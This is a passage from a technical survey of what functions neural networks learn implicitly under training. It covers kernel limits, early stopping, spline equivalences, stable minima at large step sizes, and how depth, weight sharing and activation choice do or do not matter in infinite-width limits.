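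Training may also keep the weights small without weight decay, though the evidence that Boursier and Flammarion review is mixed. In classification with the usual logarithmic loss, several results show that gradient descent approaches a function with the smallest penalty among those that separate the classes by the same margin. In regression, where the network predicts numbers, Boursier and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that gradient descent would likewise approach the fit with the smallest penalty, but Chistikov and colleagues proved in 2023 that it can instead lead to the fit with the fewest units. When the network has one input and its biases are penalised, these two fits coincide unless the data contain a long convex or concave stretch. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that this overlap may be why researchers expected training to minimise the penalty.

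## What function does training choose when no penalty is written down?

Without weight decay, the function that gradient descent learns depends on where the weights start, how their starting size changes with the width, how long training runs and how large each step is. For very wide networks with one common choice of starting size, gradient descent is known to find the fit closest to the starting function in an RKHS norm.

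### Training as kernel regression

Suppose the loss is (1/2N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² and the steps are so small that the weights θ move continuously in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. By the chain rule, the prediction at any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −(1/N) Σ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Here K(x, z) is the tangent kernel, the inner product of the output's gradients at x and at z. If the network predicts too high a value at xᵢ, training lowers the prediction there and at every other x where K(x, xᵢ) is positive.

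In a finite network K changes as the weights change, and the equation has no simple solution. Jacot and colleagues showed that K changes less during training as the width grows, and becomes constant in the limit. A rough estimate explains why. Suppose the weights have size about 1 and the sum over the k hidden units is divided by √k. Moving one weight by δ then changes the output by about δ/√k. If all the weights move in directions that change the output the same way, the total change is about k · δ/√k = δ√k, so each weight only has to move by about 1/√k to change the output by 1. In a very wide network the weights therefore hardly move, and K stays close to its starting value.

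The network is then effectively linear in its weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ are the starting weights and f₀ is the function they compute. Every gradient step is a combination of the N vectors ∇f₀(xᵢ), so the total movement θ − θ₀ is too. Any other weights that fit the data differ from the trained ones by a vector perpendicular to all N gradients, which puts them farther from θ₀. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, build on this fact: among all the weights that fit, gradient descent finds the closest to the start.

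The squared distance |θ − θ₀|² therefore acts as a parameter cost, although it appears nowhere in the objective. Minimising it over all weights that produce a given change in the function, f − f₀, gives the squared RKHS norm of that change for the kernel K. Training thus ends at the interpolant with the smallest ‖f − f₀‖, which has the form

f(x) = f₀(x) + a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_N K(x, x_N)

*Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer follows this description at every input in a bounded region and every moment of training. Earlier proofs treated one input at a time, so they could not transfer results about average prediction error from the kernel to the network.

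### Stopping early

With a fixed kernel, training corrects some errors much faster than others. Take the N × N matrix of kernel values K(xᵢ, xⱼ). Each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of values at the data points. If the starting function is zero, training has learned a fraction

1 − e^(−μt/N)

of a pattern with eigenvalue μ by time t. A pattern with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long. Smooth patterns usually have large eigenvalues and jagged ones small eigenvalues, so a network that stops early has learned the broad shape of the data and little of the jagged detail, which includes much of the noise.

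Kernel regression with an explicit penalty λ‖f‖² learns a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of the same pattern. If λ = N/t, the two fractions nearly agree when μ is very small or very large, and differ most in between. At μ = λ, for example, stopping at time t gives 0.63 and the penalty gives 0.5. Stopping at time t therefore acts much like a penalty of strength N/t.

For networks with a single input and noisy labels, Lai and colleagues prove that stopping training at a time proportional to N^(2/3) gives an average squared error of order N^(−2/3). No method can guarantee a better rate over functions with a bounded RKHS norm. If training continues until the network fits every noisy label, and the inputs are equally spaced, the error stays above a positive constant however large N is. *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression* (Yang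 and Li, 2024) extends the early-stopping result to inputs of any dimension. It shows that, when the inputs are bounded and have a probability density, early-stopped gradient descent on a wide network achieves the same rate as early-stopped kernel regression.

The negative result seems to conflict with many reports of networks that fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. Lai and colleagues suggest that most of these reports concern classification, where a "perfect" fit means every predicted label is right. A network can reach that point long before its loss approaches zero, so experimenters who stop there unintentionally stop early. To test this, Lai and colleagues trained the image classifier AlexNet after replacing none, 30% or 60% of the labels with random ones. The more labels they corrupted, the longer the network took to get every training label right, relative to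 the best stopping time. This supports their explanation for clean data, though they offer it only as a hypothesis.

### Frozen features and cubic splines

When the network has one input, the RKHS norm can become a familiar penalty. Jin and Montúfar initialise the inner weights at a size that doesn't depend on the width k, and the outer weights at about 1/√k. The output is then about √k times as sensitive to an outer weight as to an inner one. If all weights have the same learning rate, training moves almost only the outer weights, and the hidden units stay frozen. Training then minimises the sum of the squared changes in the outer weights.

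To express this sum in terms of the function, suppose that every inner weight is +1 or −1 and that the thresholds have density p(t). Let each unit with a threshold near t change its outer weight by α(t)/k. A short interval of length dt contains about k·p(t)dt thresholds, so the units there change the slope by α(t)p(t)dt in total. If h = f − f₀ is the change in the function, then h″(t) = α(t)p(t), and the sum of squared weight changes is

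(1/k) ∫ α(t)² p(t) dt = (1/k) ∫ h″(t)²/p(t) dt

Bending the function incurs a large penalty where few units have their thresholds, because each of those units must then change a lot. The penalty contains a square, like that of the smoothing spline, because the inner weights are frozen and cannot balance the outer ones as they do under weight decay. Sharing a bend equally among m units therefore divides its penalty by m.

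If the thresholds are spread evenly over the range of the data and the network starts at zero, the penalty is ∫ f″(x)² dx and the trained function is a natural cubic spline. Giving each unit a twin with the opposite outer weight makes the starting function zero. Jin and Montúfar's theorem also subtracts a suitable straight line from the labels first, because straight lines add nothing to ∫ f″(x)² dx but the weights that produce them still have to change. Under these conditions, a trained network of width k is within a distance of order 1/√k of the spline, with high probability. Stopping early, at training time t, gives approximately a smoothing spline with λ proportional to 1/t.

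For the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), the spline equals 0.2(x³ − x) between the first two points. It dips to about −0.077 near x = 0.58, although both neighbouring labels are zero. Every minimum-penalty fit under weight decay with free biases is exactly zero between those two points. The dip lets the spline spread its bending over the whole range, so its ∫ f″(x)² dx is 2.4, compared with 4 for the fit that is straight except for a parabola between 1 and 2.

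The starting distribution determines this penalty. If the inner weights and biases are Gaussian with equal variances, the factor multiplying the squared curvature is proportional to (1 + x²)², so the same curvature is penalised 25 times as heavily at x = 2 as at x = 0. Jin and Montúfar show that a suitable starting distribution can produce any such weighting. With several inputs, the penalty is an integral over all creases of each crease's squared weight divided by a factor that depends on how common such creases were at the start. If the creases start with uniformly distributed directions and offsets, the solution is a sum of terms |x − xᵢ|³, one for each data point, plus a linear function.

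Lai and colleagues use a scaling in which the inner weights contribute as much as the outer ones. For N equally spaced points on the interval from 0 to 1, the fully trained network stays within a distance of order √(log N)/(N − 1)² of the straight lines that join them. This happens because changing an outer weight adds a ramp to the function, but changing an inner weight or a bias also adds a step. A penalty on the squared sizes of many small steps is roughly a penalty on ∫ f′(x)² dx, the Dirichlet energy in one dimension, and straight lines between the data points minimise it. The architecture and data are the same as for the cubic spline, so the different result comes from how much the two layers move relative to each other.

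### When the hidden features change

How much the hidden features change during training depends on the size of the starting weights. In the network v₁(w₁·x − b₁)₊ + … + vₖ(wₖ·x − bₖ)₊, let every weight start at a size of about s. Moving each weight by δ in a helpful direction changes the output by about ksδ, so changing the output by 1 requires δ to be about 1/(ks), which is 1/(ks²) of the starting size. Up to a constant factor, ks² is the sum of the squared starting weights. The network can therefore fit the data with almost no change in its features when this sum is very large, but has to change them when it is small.

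| | Fixed-kernel limit | Feature-learning limit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting size of each weight | k^(−1/4) | k^(−1/2) |
| Starting sum of squared weights | grows like √k | stays bounded |
| Size of the random starting output | about 1 | k^(−1/2) |
| Relative change needed in each weight | k^(−1/2) | about 1 |

Dividing the output by k instead of √k, with weights of size about 1, also leads to the feature-learning limit if the learning rate is scaled to match. The output is then an average over hidden units, so an infinitely wide network can be described by the distribution of its units' weights, which changes during training. The tangent kernel changes too, so the trained function no longer depends linearly on the labels, and there is no general formula for the penalty that training minimises. Chistikov and colleagues proved that, for regression, this penalty need not be the representation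 cost.

*Born Discrete, Made Smooth* (Benko, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between two limits. The fixed-kernel limit makes training convex, but only by linearising the network around its starting weights. The feature-learning limit keeps the nonlinear movement of the units, but it loses ordinary convexity and makes results harder to transfer to finite networks. For networks with one hidden layer, the paper proposes an alternative that describes the outer weights as a smooth density over all possible hidden units and penalises the squared size and squared gradient of that density. The best density is the solution of a single linear system, so it depends linearly on the target. Like kernel regression, the method is therefore subject to the lower bounds for linear methods, although the paper presents it as a bridge between the two limits.

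Learning a parity with a fixed kernel can require an enormous number of examples. A parity is the product of m out of d inputs, each +1 or −1, and the learner doesn't know which m. There are M possible targets, where M is the number of ways to choose m inputs out of d, and these targets are uncorrelated with one another over all 2^d input combinations. A kernel fit that starts from zero combines the N functions K(x, x₁), …, K(x, x_N), which don't depend on the labels. On average over the M targets, combinations of N functions can explain at most a fraction N/M of the variance. With d = 100 and m = 10, M is about 17 trillion, so explaining half of the variance takes almost 9 trillion examples.

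A small network can compute the same target. The product depends only on the sum of the m chosen inputs, so a zigzag function of that sum with about m bends is enough. A network whose hidden weights can be trained has to find only one direction in input space, the one that gives this sum. Whether it can do so from a reasonable number of examples is a separate question, which a recent theorem settles for an idealised form of training.

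### What an infinitely wide network can learn

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) prove the theorem in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*. They replace gradient descent with Bayesian learning, which starts from a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior. It then multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by a factor that falls exponentially with its training loss. The learned network is a random draw from the resulting distribution, called the posterior.

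A Gaussian prior acts like weight decay because its log-probability subtracts a coefficient times the sum of squared weights. The large-width limit depends on how fast this coefficient grows with width, just as it depends on the starting size of the weights under gradient descent. The posterior balances the loss and this weight penalty against entropy, which measures how many settings of the weights give a similar result. If the penalty grows slowly with width, entropy outweighs it and the hidden units stay distributed as in the prior, which gives the fixed-kernel limit. At the feature-learning scaling that Vaintrob and Hänni study, all three terms have the same order. If the penalty grows faster than that, entropy becomes negligible, leaving only the loss and the weight penalty.

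They measure a target's complexity by its reduced entropy. A network of width k drawn from the prior has some probability of matching the target with a mean squared error of at most ε over all inputs. This probability shrinks roughly like e^(−ks) as k grows, and the rate s is the reduced entropy.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are uniformly distributed strings of d values ±1, that the target lies between −1 and 1, and that the depth is fixed. The activation function must be bounded, have bounded slope and not be a polynomial, which allows sigmoids but not the ReLU. Under these assumptions, an infinitely wide network learns a family of targets from a number of examples polynomial in d if and only if a network of some polynomial width does. Both networks learn the family exactly when a network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, can compute the targets with an error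 that tends to zero. This is equivalent to the reduced entropy growing at most polynomially.

The proof converts narrow networks into wide ones and vice versa. To widen a small, accurate network, Vaintrob and Hänni replace each hidden unit with many units whose weights are close to the original's, so the wide network computes nearly the same function. Because the small network has only a few hidden units to copy, wide networks like this are not too improbable under the prior, and the reduced entropy is small.

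Vaintrob and Hänni turn the wide network into a narrow one by keeping a random sample of its units. The distribution of these units was learned from the data and might depend on a huge number of weak patterns, so sampling is harder to justify than it would be for independent draws from a known distribution. But the eigenvalues of each layer's kernel add up to at most 1, so at most 1/λ₀ of them can be as large as a chosen cutoff λ₀. The sampled units keep their learned behaviour in the few directions that correspond to these eigenvalues. In all other directions, fresh random noise from the prior replaces what the units had learned, and they prove that this changes the output by an amount proportional to √λ₀. The narrow network is close to the infinitely wide one at each of the 2^d inputs, not just on average.

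Parities can therefore be learned in the feature-learning limit from polynomially many examples, even if m grows with d, while a fixed kernel can need more than polynomially many. But the theorem bounds the number of examples, not the computing time, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that gradient descent finds the posterior. The exponents of the polynomials also grow with depth, so the bounds are of little practical use for deep networks.

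### Large steps and flat minima

The kernel results rely on small steps. Large steps restrict the learned function in another way, wherever the weights start. Near a minimum, the loss is shaped like a bowl. In a direction with curvature h, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh at each step. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the previous one and the weights move away. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at a minimum whose largest curvature is at most 2/η.

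Mulayoff and colleagues turned this condition into a bound on the function in 2021. As Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, state it, a network with one input and one hidden layer that fits the data exactly at a stable minimum satisfies

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2

where the weight g depends only on the training inputs. The bound follows from the gradients that define the tangent kernel. At an exact fit, the largest curvature is at least the squared length of the output's gradient averaged over the data. The output constant contributes 1 to this squared length. A unit with outer weight v and inner weight w contributes |w|²A² + |v|²B², where A is the average height over the data of a ramp with slope 1 at the unit's threshold. B is the fraction of the data on which the unit is active, multiplied by √(1 +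 x̄²), where x̄ is the average of those inputs. By the inequality that gave neural balance, the unit's contribution is at least 2|v||w|AB. Stability therefore requires

1 + 2 Σ |vᵢ||wᵢ|AᵢBᵢ ≤ 2/η

Taking g(t) as the smaller of the two values of AB for right-facing and left-facing units at t gives the bound on f.

For the four points above, g(1.5) is about 0.28. The single neuron 2(x − 1.5)₊ bends by 2 at x = 1.5, so its weighted total is about 0.56, and gradient descent cannot settle stably at this function if η is greater than about 0.94. A large step size limits the total bending of f, as weight decay does, but it doesn't minimise the bending, so every function below the limit remains possible. Nacson and colleagues extend the bound to several inputs, where f has creases instead of bends.

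This early work assumed an exact fit, which is undesirable when the labels are noisy. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed the assumption for networks with one input in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*. They prove that, however wide the network is, gradient descent can settle at a function that fits N noisy labels exactly only if the step size is as small as order 1/N². Away from the ends of the data, stable solutions have an average squared error of order N^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors. This matches the rate for weight decay and is better than the rate for any kernel method. The result requires the training loss to fall below the noise level. This happened in their experiments, but they don't prove it in general. Larger steps in those experiments gave functions with fewer bends, and the prediction error was lowest at an intermediate step size.

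The restriction to points away from the ends matters because g is nearly zero at the ends. For a unit that is active on only one of N data points, g is of order 1/N², so the unit can have a steep slope and still satisfy the bound. There are only two ends with one input variable, but with many, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, and a crease can cut off a small cap in any of a huge number of directions.

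Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, study inputs spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1. Near the surface, g is proportional to (1 − |t|)^(d+2), where |t| is the distance of the crease from the centre. With 10 inputs, halving the distance between the crease and the surface makes g about 4,000 times smaller. They prove that the worst-case gap between training and prediction error over all stable solutions cannot shrink faster than N^(−2/(d+1)), whereas weight decay achieves N^(−1/4) whatever the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, halving this worst-case gap would take at least 10¹⁵ times as much data for stable solutions, and 16 times as much with weight decay.

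This weakness appeared in their experiments. A network with 2,048 hidden units learned a linear function of 10 inputs from 512 examples with noise of variance 1. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit was active on at most about 10% of the data but kept large weights, and the mean squared error was about 1.1, so the network had mostly memorised the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, the error was about 0.055. The first result shows that stability alone did not prevent memorisation. The comparison does not show how much worse large steps are than small ones, because the weight decay also changed.

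The failure also depends on the shape of the data. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) show that the worst case is a sphere, where a single crease can separate any data point from all the others. For N distinct points on a sphere of radius 1, they construct a network with at most N units that fits arbitrary labels between −D and D, with curvature at most 1 + (D² + 2)/N. So for large N, even a step size close to 2 is compatible with complete memorisation. If the inputs lie on a few m-dimensional flat pieces inside the larger space, the gap between training and prediction error shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/(2m+4)), up to logarithmic factors. The exponent depends on m, not d, because a crease can separate the data on each piece only in the directions along that piece.

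In an experiment with 50 inputs and noise of variance 1, a network trained on points from a sphere had an error of 1.02 against the true function at the training points, so it had memorised the noise. The same training on points from 20 lines gave an error of 0.07. MNIST images of handwritten digits lie only roughly near low-dimensional pieces like these lines. With 30,000 of these images as inputs, the network still fitted little of the noise for tens of thousands of steps, whereas it fitted the noise quickly with the same number of Gaussian random inputs.

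## Which architectural details disappear in the limit, and which remain?

An architecture sets the number of layers and units, how they are connected, which weights are shared and the nonlinear function each unit applies. Most exact results about which of these matter concern the fixed-kernel limit. In that limit, an architecture affects training only through its kernel, so two architectures with the same kernel learn the same function if they start from the same function.

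### Width and individual neurons

The order of the neurons never matters. Swapping two hidden units along with all their weights leaves the function unchanged at any width.

In the fixed-kernel limit, each unit's particular starting weights stop mattering. The tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of contributions from its k units. If the starting weights are random and independent, the average contribution converges to its expected value as k grows. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves this for activations whose size and slope grow at most linearly. The random error shrinks as 1/√k, a rate that Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found numerically for the kernel of random ReLU units in *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points*. The distribution of the network's starting output also approaches a Gaussian, and its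 fourth cumulant, which measures the remaining departure, falls as 1/k.

With weight decay, a network with one hidden layer doesn't need infinite width, because N + 1 units are enough for N data points. In the feature-learning limit, the network's function depends on the distribution of the units' weights and no longer on the number of units.

### Depth in the fixed-kernel limit

In a fully connected network, every unit receives every output of the layer before it. If such a network uses ReLUs and every input has length 1, its tangent kernel depends only on u = x·z, the cosine of the angle between two inputs x and z.

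All kernels of this form have the same eigenfunctions. On a circle these are sines and cosines, and on higher-dimensional spheres they are the spherical harmonics, wave patterns that also have a frequency k. The kernels differ only in their eigenvalues μₖ. If Aₖ² is the total squared amplitude of a function at frequency k, its squared RKHS norm is

A₀²/μ₀ + A₁²/μ₁ + A₂²/μ₂ + …

If the eigenvalues of two kernels stay within a constant factor of each other, any function with a finite norm under one kernel also has a finite norm under the other, and the two kernels define the same space. So to compare the spaces, it is enough to compare how fast the eigenvalues fall.

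In *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, Bietti and Bach (2020) show that how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall depends on its values for nearly identical and nearly opposite inputs. Let t = 1 − u, where u is the cosine of the angle between the inputs, so t is small when they are close. If the kernel equals a polynomial in t plus a term ctᵛ for small t, where v is not a whole number, the eigenvalues fall as k^(−(d+2v−1)), unless the kernel's behaviour for nearly opposite inputs cancels this term. Similarly, a corner in a function makes its high-frequency Fourier coefficients fall slowly.

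For ReLU networks the kernel comes from two functions of u. The first, κ₀(u), is 1 minus the angle between the inputs divided by π. For close inputs the angle is about √(2t), so κ₀ is about 1 − (√2/π)√t. The second, κ₁(u), is 1 − t plus a term of order t^(3/2). Both the similarity S between hidden features and the tangent kernel K equal u for a network with a single layer of weights, and each further layer updates them by

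S_new = κ₁(S)

K_new = K κ₀(S) + S_new

At every depth, S is 1 − t plus higher powers of t, so κ₀(S) contributes a √t term and none of lower power. The exponent v is therefore 1/2 regardless of depth, and the eigenvalues fall as k^(−d).

The Laplace kernel, e^(−c|x − z|), has the same leading behaviour. On the sphere, |x − z| is exactly √(2t), so for close inputs the kernel is about 1 − c√(2t). The Gaussian kernel depends on |x − z|² = 2t, so its expansion in t has no fractional powers. Its eigenvalues fall faster than any power of k, and its function space contains only extremely smooth functions.

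Geifman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved that the Laplace kernel and the tangent kernel with L = 2 have the same RKHS, and that the RKHSs for deeper networks contain it. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, proved the reverse inclusion by expanding both kernels in powers of u. The coefficient of uⁿ falls as n^(−3/2) for the Laplace kernel and at least as fast for the tangent kernel. Subtracting the tangent kernel from a large enough multiple of the Laplace kernel therefore leaves a valid kernel, which implies the inclusion.

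Biases matter at L = 2. Without them, the eigenvalues are zero at odd frequencies from 3 upwards, so the network cannot learn those frequencies in this limit. Adding either biases that start at zero or another layer makes these eigenvalues nonzero.

### The same space with different norms

Kernels with the same function space can still give different predictions. Without biases, the recursion gives the √t term a coefficient of (√2/π)L(L − 1)/2. The kernel's value for identical inputs is L, so the coefficient relative to that value grows in proportion to L − 1. Deeper kernels are therefore more sharply peaked and penalise high frequencies less.

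Depth changes the predictions even with a single training example. If the starting function is zero and the example has the label 1, the prediction at any other input is the kernel between that input and the example, divided by the kernel between the example and itself. At an angle of 10° from the example, a network with L = 2 predicts 0.96 and one with L = 5 predicts 0.89. At 60° the predictions are 0.47 and 0.42.

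The constant c in the Laplace kernel can account for part of this difference, and Geifman and colleagues found that deeper networks match larger values of c. The match is only approximate, and *An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) reports a remaining discrepancy after fitting the Laplace kernel to a depth-3 tangent kernel. The kernels differ more away from the sphere, because the Laplace kernel depends only on the distance between inputs, while the ReLU kernels also depend on the inputs' lengths.

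These differences have little effect on accuracy. Bietti and Bach used tangent kernels with L from 2 to 5 to classify MNIST digits and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, training each on 50,000 images. Accuracy ranged from 98.46% to 98.53% on MNIST and from 90.50% to 90.65% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 98.39% and 90.38% for the Laplace kernel. Across 90 small data sets, Geifman and colleagues report an average accuracy of 81.95% for tangent kernels and 81.74% for a Laplace kernel adjusted to depend on input length in the same way.

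Trained deep networks can do much better than these kernels. Geifman and colleagues compared methods on HIGGS, a data set of 11 million particle collisions, scoring each by the probability, in percent, that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The tangent kernel scored 82.1, the adjusted Laplace kernel 82.0 and a shallow neural network from earlier work 81.6. A deep network from that earlier work scored 88.5. The comparison did not control for differences in training, but it fits Bietti and Bach's conclusion that the fixed-kernel limit is unsatisfactory for understanding depth. Their theorem shows that depth has little effect in this limit, but it does not cover the effect of depth when features change or under weight decay.

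### One hidden layer with a deep network's kernel

With a free choice of activation, a single hidden layer can match a deep network's kernel exactly, including its constants. Simon, Anand and DeWeese (2021), in *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove this for fully connected networks whose inputs all have the same length. They write the activation as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂, …. If two standard Gaussian variables have correlation u, the average product of hⱼ of the first and hₘ of the second is uᵐ when j = m and zero otherwise. With Gaussian inner weights, the values a hidden unit receives for two inputs are such a pair. An activation b₀h₀ + b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + … therefore gives the tangent kernel

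b₀² + 2b₁²u + 3b₂²u² + 4b₃²u³ + …

In the factor m + 1 that multiplies bₘ²uᵐ, the outer weights contribute 1 and the inner weights contribute m. The kernel of any fully connected network is a power series a₀ + a₁u + a₂u² + … with no negative coefficients, so a network with one hidden layer can reproduce it by setting bₘ = ±√(aₘ/(m + 1)). The signs are arbitrary, so many different activations have the same kernel. Some kernels, however, can come only from networks with exactly one nonlinear hidden layer.

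Simon and colleagues tested the idea by designing an activation function that makes a network with one hidden layer imitate a ReLU network with four. Networks with polynomial activations usually diverged in training, so the researchers combined a ReLU with a cosine and a straight line and tuned the combination numerically. They trained networks of width 4,096 on 800 examples from a wine-quality data set. The shallow network's training and test errors stayed close to the deep network's throughout training. On another data set, the agreement could be poor when they did not scale every input to the same length.

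The theorem supports the suggestion that depth may not be important for fully connected networks, but only where the kernel stays fixed. Where the kernel changes, the HIGGS scores are evidence against it.

### Weight sharing in convolutional networks

A convolutional network for images applies each small filter at every position, so all positions share the same weights. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of activations. A locally connected network has the same connections but gives each position its own weights. Weight sharing is usually considered a main reason convolutional networks work well on images.

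Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, prove that weight sharing sometimes has no effect in an infinite limit. They study Bayesian learning, where the random starting weights define a prior over functions. As the number of channels grows, this prior becomes a Gaussian process, meaning that the outputs for any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel then determines the prior by giving the covariance of the outputs for each pair of inputs, and learning is kernel regression with that kernel. This kernel generally differs from the tangent kernel.

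Two positions are enough to see why sharing disappears. Let h₁(x) and h₂(x) be the activations of one channel at two positions in image x, and let the output be v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x), where v₁ and v₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance between the outputs for images x and z is the average of

h₁(x)h₁(z) + h₂(x)h₂(z)

The cross terms, such as h₁(x)h₂(z), vanish because the average of v₁v₂ is zero. Sharing a filter changes how h₁ relates to h₂, but not how h₁(x) relates to h₁(z), because the network applies the same filter to a given position in both images with or without sharing. The covariance is therefore the same in both cases. The same argument applies to every layer, because the covariance at matching positions in one layer depends only on matching positions in the layer below.

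Pooling restores the effect of weight sharing. A pooling layer averages the activations over positions before the output layer, so the output becomes v(h₁(x) + h₂(x))/2 and the cross terms remain in the kernel. If z is a copy of x shifted by one position, a shared filter gives h₂(z) = h₁(x), and the cross terms make the two images similar under the kernel. Without shared weights, pooling doesn't change the predictions in this limit.

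In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, wide trained networks sometimes approached the accuracy of the corresponding Gaussian processes. But the best finite convolutional networks without pooling clearly outperformed their infinite counterparts, especially ReLU networks trained with large learning rates. Fully connected and locally connected networks showed no such gap, which suggests that weight sharing helps finite networks trained by gradient descent. Novak and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture, because their experiments did not separate the effects of finite width from those of the training method.

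### Locality and other symmetries

The pattern of connections remains in the limit. A fully connected network's kernel depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way changes neither, so the kernel's predictions stay the same and make no use of which pixels are neighbours. Local filters do use this information, and in Novak and colleagues' experiments, both finite and infinite locally connected networks outperformed fully connected ones on CIFAR-10. Adding shared weights and pooling gave the best results in both cases.

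Once the connections are local, the kernel's exact formula seems to matter much less. Geifman and colleagues built kernels for CIFAR-10 by applying a simple kernel to small image patches and then repeatedly to patches of the resulting values. With 50,000 training images, the tangent kernel of a convolutional network reached 66.4% accuracy, while the patch construction reached 65.2% with the Laplace kernel and 66.8% with the Gaussian kernel.

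### The activation function

Whether the activation's smoothness matters depends on whether the inner weights can grow. In the fixed-kernel limit, these weights hardly move, and smoothness has a large effect. Bietti and Bach show that infinitely differentiable activations, under a mild condition on their derivatives, give kernels whose eigenvalues decay faster than any power law, so the kernel's function space contains only very smooth functions.

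Depth also matters with step activations, which jump from 0 to 1. With frozen hidden weights, the exponent v is 1/2 for L = 2, 1/4 for L = 3 and 1/8 for L = 4, so each added layer enlarges the space. The equality across depths therefore holds for ReLU networks but not for fully connected networks in general.

Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, reach a different conclusion for a norm that lets inner weights take any size. A function of depth L has norm at most 1 if it is a weighted sum of activated functions of depth L − 1, each with norm at most 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Limits of such sums also count. If the first-layer weights of a ReLU network are suitably scaled, its norm is at most the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. With one hidden layer, this norm is equivalent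 to the weight-decay penalty, but in deeper networks the two differ.

Under this norm, common activations such as the leaky ReLU, the GELU and the SiLU give the same space as the ReLU at any fixed depth. The norms are equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant times the other. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a constant between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. The GELU and the SiLU are smooth and resemble the ReLU for large inputs.

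For the leaky ReLU, written ℓ(t), part of the proof is a short identity:

(t)₊ = (ℓ(t) + αℓ(−t))/(1 − α²)

Two leaky ReLU units can replace one ReLU, with a total absolute weight of 1/(1 − α). Replacing the ReLUs in every hidden layer this way multiplies the norm by at most 1/(1 − α)^(L−1), which is only 1.09 for α = 0.01 and L = 10. For the GELU, the function GELU(st)/s approaches the ReLU as s grows, so the GELU norm never exceeds the ReLU norm. In the other direction, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that the ReLU norm is at most a multiple of the GELU norm, and this multiple grows like 1.516^L. The corresponding multiple for the SiLU grows like 1.400^L. Going from L = 2 to L = 10 increases these multiples by factors of about 28 and 15. Both are upper bounds, so the norms may be closer.

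The two results on smooth activations are compatible. A GELU unit has a rounded corner that gets sharper as its inner weight grows. The fixed-kernel limit keeps the inner weights near their starting size, which preserves the rounding, but Nakhleh and Nowak's norm allows the corner to become arbitrarily sharp. The best function for a GELU network may contain exact ReLU units, which finite GELU networks can only approximate.

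The equivalence doesn't carry over directly to weight decay, because the rescaling that leads to neural balance relies on a positive factor passing unchanged through the activation, which is false for the GELU and SiLU. The equivalence also doesn't cover sigmoids, because they level off for large inputs and the same rescaled limit is therefore zero instead of a ReLU.

### Starting weights and the optimiser

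The overall size of the initial weights determines whether the hidden features change during training, and their relative size across layers can change the function space even when the features stay fixed. The theorem in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* uses a scaling under which only the outer weights contribute to the limiting kernel. For ReLUs this leaves κ₁, whose fractional exponent is 3/2, so by Bietti and Bach's result the eigenvalues fall as k^(−d−2). When the inner weights contribute equally, the eigenvalues fall as k^(−d).

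For inputs on a circle, where d = 2, the two eigenvalue decay rates are k^(−4) and k^(−2). Since the norm divides by the eigenvalues, it penalises a wave of frequency k in proportion to k⁴ or k², which is the same, up to constants, as penalising its squared second or first derivative. The same change in scaling determined whether networks with a single input gave cubic splines or nearly straight segments.

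In deep networks, the starting scale also affects how signals pass through the layers. If the inner weights have variance σ² divided by the number of inputs to a layer, a ReLU layer multiplies the mean squared size of a small disturbance by σ²/2. With σ² = 1.8, about 12% of this mean squared size remains after 20 layers. The value σ² = 2, which Howard and colleagues call critical, keeps it constant.

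Simon and colleagues found that the scale of the activation function affected accuracy on a parity task. They trained networks on half of the 2,048 possible strings of 11 values ±1 and tested them on the other half. One network used the activation 10 sin(6z) and another used ½ sin(6z), so their kernels were identical apart from a factor of 400. The first averaged 82% accuracy and the second reached 100% in every run. They expected 75% from an idealised kernel of this type, because it predicts reliably only when the training set contains the opposite of the test string and is otherwise at chance. The fixed-kernel limit therefore cannot explain the perfect result. The reason may be that smaller starting outputs generally require larger changes in the features, but Simon and colleagues leave the explanation open.

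The optimiser also remains important. Large learning rates have an advantage in convolutional networks, and step size limits which minima are stable. Bayesian learning and gradient descent generally lead to different kernels, even at infinite width.

### Do architectures fall into universality classes?

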